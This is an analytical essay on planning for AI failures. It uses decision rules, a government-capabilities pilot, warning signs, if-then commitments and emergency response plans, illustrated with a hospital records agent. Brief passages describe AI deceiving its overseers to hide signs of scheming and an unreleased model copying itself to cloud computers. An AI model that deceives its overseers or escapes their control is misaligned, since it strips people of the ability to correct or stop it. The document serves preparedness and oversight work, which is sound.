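A cautious supplier could choose the measure with the smaller worst loss, which is batches, at 30 compared with 90 for monitoring. This rule, called minimax, ignores everything except the worst case, so the supplier would still choose batches if monitoring reduced the loss from the slow failure to zero.

Minimax regret takes both failures into account. Regret is the difference between what a measure costs in a given failure and what the best available measure would have cost. The supplier chooses the measure with the smallest worst regret:

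| Measure | Regret in the fast failure | Regret in the slow failure | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster monitoring | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Updates in batches | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Batches are again the best choice. They are also the robust choice if the supplier could survive a loss of 40 but not 90, because they are acceptable in both failures, though best in only one.

To compare expected losses, the supplier needs p, the chance that the next failure is the fast one:

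Monitoring: 90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 80p

Batches: 30p + 25(1 − p) = 25 + 5p

The two expected losses are equal when p, the probability of the fast failure, is 0.2. Below that, monitoring has the lower expected loss.

The supplier's engineers can use this result without agreeing on p. If one says 30 per cent and another says 70, both should choose batches. If one says 5 per cent and the other 30, they only need to settle whether p is above 20 per cent.

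The threshold is only as reliable as the losses used to calculate it. If the fast failure caused a loss of 60 under monitoring instead of 90, the threshold would be 33 per cent. If the loss were 150, the threshold would be 11 per cent. The engineers may agree about the probability but disagree about the damage.

### Planning without weights

Mengesha and colleagues recommend against weighting scenarios by probability when uncertainty is deep. Even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as written, so they think it unwise to prepare for that one alone. Planners who leave out probabilities also have one less number to adjust in favour of a measure they already want.

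But the choice of scenarios then implicitly weights the results. If the supplier has one fast scenario and one slow one, the average loss is 50 for monitoring and 27.5 for batches. If it adds four more slow scenarios with the same losses as the first, the averages become 23.3 for monitoring and 25.8 for batches. The supplier would now choose monitoring, although nothing about the agent or the hospitals has changed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that adding explicit weights would bring back the predictions they want to avoid.

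Adding copies of a scenario doesn't change minimax regret, but adding a single new scenario can reverse the choice. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the agent and every hospital needs a repair at once. If the loss is 20 with monitoring and 100 with batches, because some hospitals have to wait, the worst regret for batches rises to 80. The supplier would then choose monitoring, however rare such attacks are. Someone therefore has to decide which scenarios to include in the table, which is hard to do without considering how likely they are.

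The same difficulty affects larger decisions about advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues set out the usual argument for preparing early. If very capable AI arrives soon and governments aren't ready, the harm could be severe, whereas experts and testing facilities acquired too early will still be useful later. Taken far enough, this argument could justify almost any expense. But money spent on speculative dangers is unavailable for present ones, and badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

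Sarma and colleagues separate preparations that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as the expertise to test it, from those that depend on when it arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if it arrives soon, while waiting to see how jobs change makes sense if it arrives late. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar test to government measures. Among other things, a measure must cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risk never materialises, and must not disadvantage more cautious companies or countries.

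Jackson makes a related case for resilience, the ability to withstand failures and recover from them. He argues that a country that adopts advanced AI later but handles its failures better could end up ahead of one that adopts it first. His four scenarios all assume that AI brings large benefits and differ only in the damage it does, so they are a limited test of whether resilience would be worth building if AI's benefits were small.

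A readable copy of each hospital's allergy list, made every night, would pass most of these tests because it helps in a fast failure, a slow one or a cyberattack. But a planner who accepts only cheap measures that help everywhere may end up with many small improvements and nothing that stops the worst failure.

### A pilot for government capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot in August 2026 that applies such rules to governments. Capability-based planning, the method they adapted, starts by asking what a government must be able to do in many different crises. The team chose four classes of threat and described each with three two-valued axes:

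| Threat class | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | a few actors have the capability, or many | tangible or intangible harm | AI has or hasn't begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | intended or unintended | authorised or unauthorised use | AI acts alone or needs human approval |
| AI and biology | intended or unintended | authorised or unauthorised use | a few actors have the capability, or many |
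| AI and cyberattacks | intended or unintended | a few actors have the capability, or many | AI acts alone or needs human approval |

Three axes give eight combinations per class, as in the morphological analysis of the records agent. That would make 32 scenarios in total, but the paper elsewhere gives the number as 28 and 29. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team preferred the more severe one, which adds another hidden weighting toward severe outcomes.

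The team then listed 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing AI systems already in use. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three screening questions:

1. Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
2. Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
3. Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

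The rater also scores effectiveness and side effects, each on a three-point scale. The lowest score for side effects means the action requires only money and effort. The highest means harm that lasts for years after the action ends, or that falls on people who were in little danger from the crisis.

For the records agent, the supplier could rate "freeze deletions" in the Friday-night scenario. The freeze is needed, works very well and has small side effects. But the supplier could use it in time only if the technician on call already had permission, so the answer to the second question would be no.

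A government can apply any of five decision rules to the finished table. Each rule counts the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions:

| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No-regret | at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | at least partly effective, at no cost beyond money and effort |
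| No substitute | at least partly effective, and nothing could replace it |
| Worst case | the same as "no substitute", but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

The two forms of coordination, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which containing deployed AI systems came top with 32 per cent of scenarios and mobilising institutions counted in just 4 per cent. Containment could decide the outcome of a few crises, although coordination helped a little in many.

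Governments would have to prepare almost all of these capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biology (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), where existing institutions could provide more of what was needed.

Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. A government that lacked any one of the 12 would fail, according to the team's ratings. Even if it had all 12, and each worked 95 per cent of the time independently of the others, they would all work at the same time only 54 per cent of the time.

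The pilot shows little more than that a small team can build such a table. The researchers did all the rating themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. No government has faced most of these crises, so many of the answers are informed guesses. Mengesha and colleagues say that they consider the ranking tentative.

The agreement between rules also comes partly from how they are defined. Any capability that counts under "decisive only" or "do no harm" also counts under "no-regret", and any that counts under "worst case" also counts under "no substitute". This overlap doesn't force the rankings to match, but it makes similar rankings less surprising. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government might be able to act before it has agreed on a strategy, if more raters find the same pattern. Those raters would need to find it among rules that overlap less.

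The result for loss of control also makes the ranking harder to use. If a response needs 12 capabilities together, a government that has ten and adds the next one in the ranking still fails. It would need to choose whole sets of capabilities instead of ranking them one at a time.

Some of the recommendations don't depend on the ratings, such as naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis beforehand. This takes few resources and addresses a problem that exercises also tend to expose. Britain already assesses 23 national response capabilities, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, no body is responsible for working out which ones an AI crisis would require.

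### Signs that a plan needs to change

The best preparations may change from one year to the next. A signpost is an observable event, agreed in advance, that shows which scenario is unfolding and that a plan must be revisited. A trigger adds a specific threshold and an action, such as "if two hospitals report the same wrong deletion within an hour of an update, hold the next batch".

The 20 per cent threshold helps the supplier decide which signs are worth watching. Suppose it puts the chance of the fast failure at 10 per cent and so has chosen monitoring. Then two hospitals report the same wrong deletion just after an update. If the supplier thinks this near miss is three times as likely before a fast failure as before a slow one, the odds of a fast failure rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25 per cent chance, and it should switch to batches. A sign only twice as likely before a fast failure would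 raise the chance to 18 per cent, too low to change the decision.

A sign also has to appear early enough to leave time for the preparation. Suppose the supplier wants separate backups at every hospital before agents can do 40 hours of clerical work between human checks, and the backups take a year to build. A trigger set at 40 hours would be easy to understand, but the backups would be finished a year late. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every seven months, the supplier can wait until it reaches about 12 hours before starting to build. If it doubles every four months, the supplier must start at five hours, and if it doubles every 89 days, at a little over two.

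According to Sarma and colleagues, planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow AI progress if, for example, AI systems can complete multiweek software projects autonomously or have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

Neither trigger had clearly been met by autumn 2026. METR's measurements were already unreliable for tasks of around 16 hours, well short of several weeks, so they could not show whether agents had reached the software trigger. OpenAI reported that its agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. That figure suggests agents still struggle with work much shorter than a multiweek project, but it doesn't measure what share of all AI research they have automated.

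The research trigger is also open to interpretation. If AI writes 80 per cent of a company's code but people still choose every experiment, the company could plausibly claim to be far above or far below the 50 per cent threshold. The companies hold most of the evidence. Sarma and colleagues want them to develop standard measures, but recognise that each has competitive reasons not to publish its figures if the others do not.

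Sarma and colleagues warn against treating these signs as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI systems had already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, yet no single achievement had changed policy dramatically. The researchers would use the signs to decide when to reconsider preparations, since nobody can foresee the circumstances in which an AI system will cross a threshold.

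This makes more sense for expensive decisions that are hard to reverse, such as replacing the records agent's model, than for the freeze on deletions. The freeze is cheap and easy to lift, so software can still start it automatically.

The right sign to act on also depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems can demonstrably do, because waiting for widespread use could be too late. Help for workers can wait until job losses appear, but governments have to set up the programmes beforehand. After 26 exercises on AI's economic and social effects, Smith and colleagues recommended emergency funds that legislators approve in advance and that become available when job losses pass a set level.

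Some signs may be hard to see even if everyone agrees on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators that people are losing control of AI, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These would be good reasons to change a plan, but a system that deceives its overseers successfully would show none of them. A lack of warning signs is therefore less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary software fault.

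### If-then commitments

Some AI developers have published if-then commitments, promising specific precautions if their models reach certain dangerous capabilities. A developer might promise to tighten security around a model that can give expert help with biological weapons. The developer can decide who will act and how without predicting when a model will gain that ability.

The parties can still disagree over whether a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose the supplier promises to switch off the agent if more than 0.5 per cent of its deletions are wrong. A hospital checks 200 deletions and finds two errors, or 1 per cent. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1 and 3.6 per cent, so the supplier can argue that the breach is unproven. If the hospital found 20 errors in 2,000 deletions, the range would be 0.6 to 1.5 per cent, entirely above the limit. Such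 disputes would be much easier to settle if the parties agreed beforehand on the sample size, who takes the sample and what counts as an error.

Mengesha and colleagues report that developers' published thresholds for advanced AI differ substantially, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has passed one.

A developer can also withdraw its promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Mengesha and colleagues, any slowdown now depends on verifiable measures by Anthropic's rivals. There is a serious argument for that condition, because a company that stops alone may lose its position while others continue. But outsiders can't base an emergency plan on a promise that the company may change when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage.

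Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to be able to verify and enforce these commitments. Fist and colleagues describe one way to do this for AI that automates AI research. A government would specify the level at which automation is likely to pose severe risks. Above that level, it would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of this plan would outweigh the drawbacks, and they say governments won't be able to carry it out unless they prepare now.

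More simply, the hospitals can write the 0.5 per cent limit into the supplier's contract, along with the right to disconnect the agent themselves. The supplier then can't abandon the limit just because a competitor has none.

### What a response plan has to name

Once people have agreed that a trigger has been met, they need to know who does what. RAND's *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* recommends that plans set out responsibilities, what information people must share, how they will coordinate, and which other systems a failure could affect. It describes the process of writing a plan as being as important as the document, because responders have had little experience of large incidents.

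In October 2025 RAND also published an outline of a response plan for losing control of an AI system. Mengesha and colleagues consider it detailed but object that it covers only one class of threat. As an example of what such a plan has to handle, they describe an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers. The government would need to know who would detect this, which agency would take charge and whom to consult. It would also need legal power to get access to the cloud companies and order a shutdown.

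Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, find no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. If a plan names every official but doesn't specify what triggers a response, they could all wait for someone else to declare an emergency.

A plan for the records agent could fit on one page:

| What the plan names | Entry |
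|---|---|
| Trigger | the same wrong deletion at two hospitals, or an alarm from the monitor |
| First action | freeze deletions at all 200 hospitals |
| Who may order it | the technician on call, without asking anyone |
| Who must hear within an hour | a named contact at each hospital, from a list kept on paper |
| Information to share | which hospitals have the faulty version, and which records are missing |
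| How hospitals keep working | last night's allergy list and paper forms |
| Who may restart the agent | the supplier's manager and a hospital representative, together |

The entry about how hospitals keep working also affects the others, because a technician will freeze the agent more readily if she knows the wards can manage without it.

Governments may have a plan but lack the power to carry it out. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the UK was in this position. Its report, as Gevao describes it in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, divides the work into anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. It calls for emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. It also calls for mandatory reporting of serious incidents by companies and regular tests of the government's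 readiness, with leading AI companies taking part.

Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that officials might need to act within hours under laws up to 50 years old. He feared they would be pulling levers and "finding that they're not really attached to anything". In his 34 proposals, he accepts that companies will release more dangerous models than he would like, and concentrates on dealing with the consequences.

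Emergency powers carry risks too. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that many American states define a disaster so broadly that a governor could use old laws to make sweeping and perhaps irreversible decisions about AI. It recommends that legislators limit the scope and length of these powers now and require objective findings before anyone uses them. Public anxiety or a company's internal warning that no outsider had examined would not be enough. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several states set limits only after governors had used their powers. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

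The two proposals conflict most over speed. An independent check protects people from a needless shutdown, but in July 2026 OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. A government that had to wait for certainty about the cause would have acted after the attack was over. One compromise is to let officials take a narrow, reversible step at once that expires after a day or two unless an independent body confirms the need. The supplier could similarly let its technician freeze deletions for 12 hours but require her to involve a manager and a hospital representative to extend the freeze.

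Chatham House suggests that governments draft crisis agreements now and leave disputes over enforcement, cost and sovereignty until they decide whether to bring the agreements into force. They would still have to settle the hardest questions during the emergency, but they could start from an existing draft. Chatham House adds that some international bodies could act without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, already has arrangements for coordinating responses to financial crises and could extend them to shocks caused by AI.
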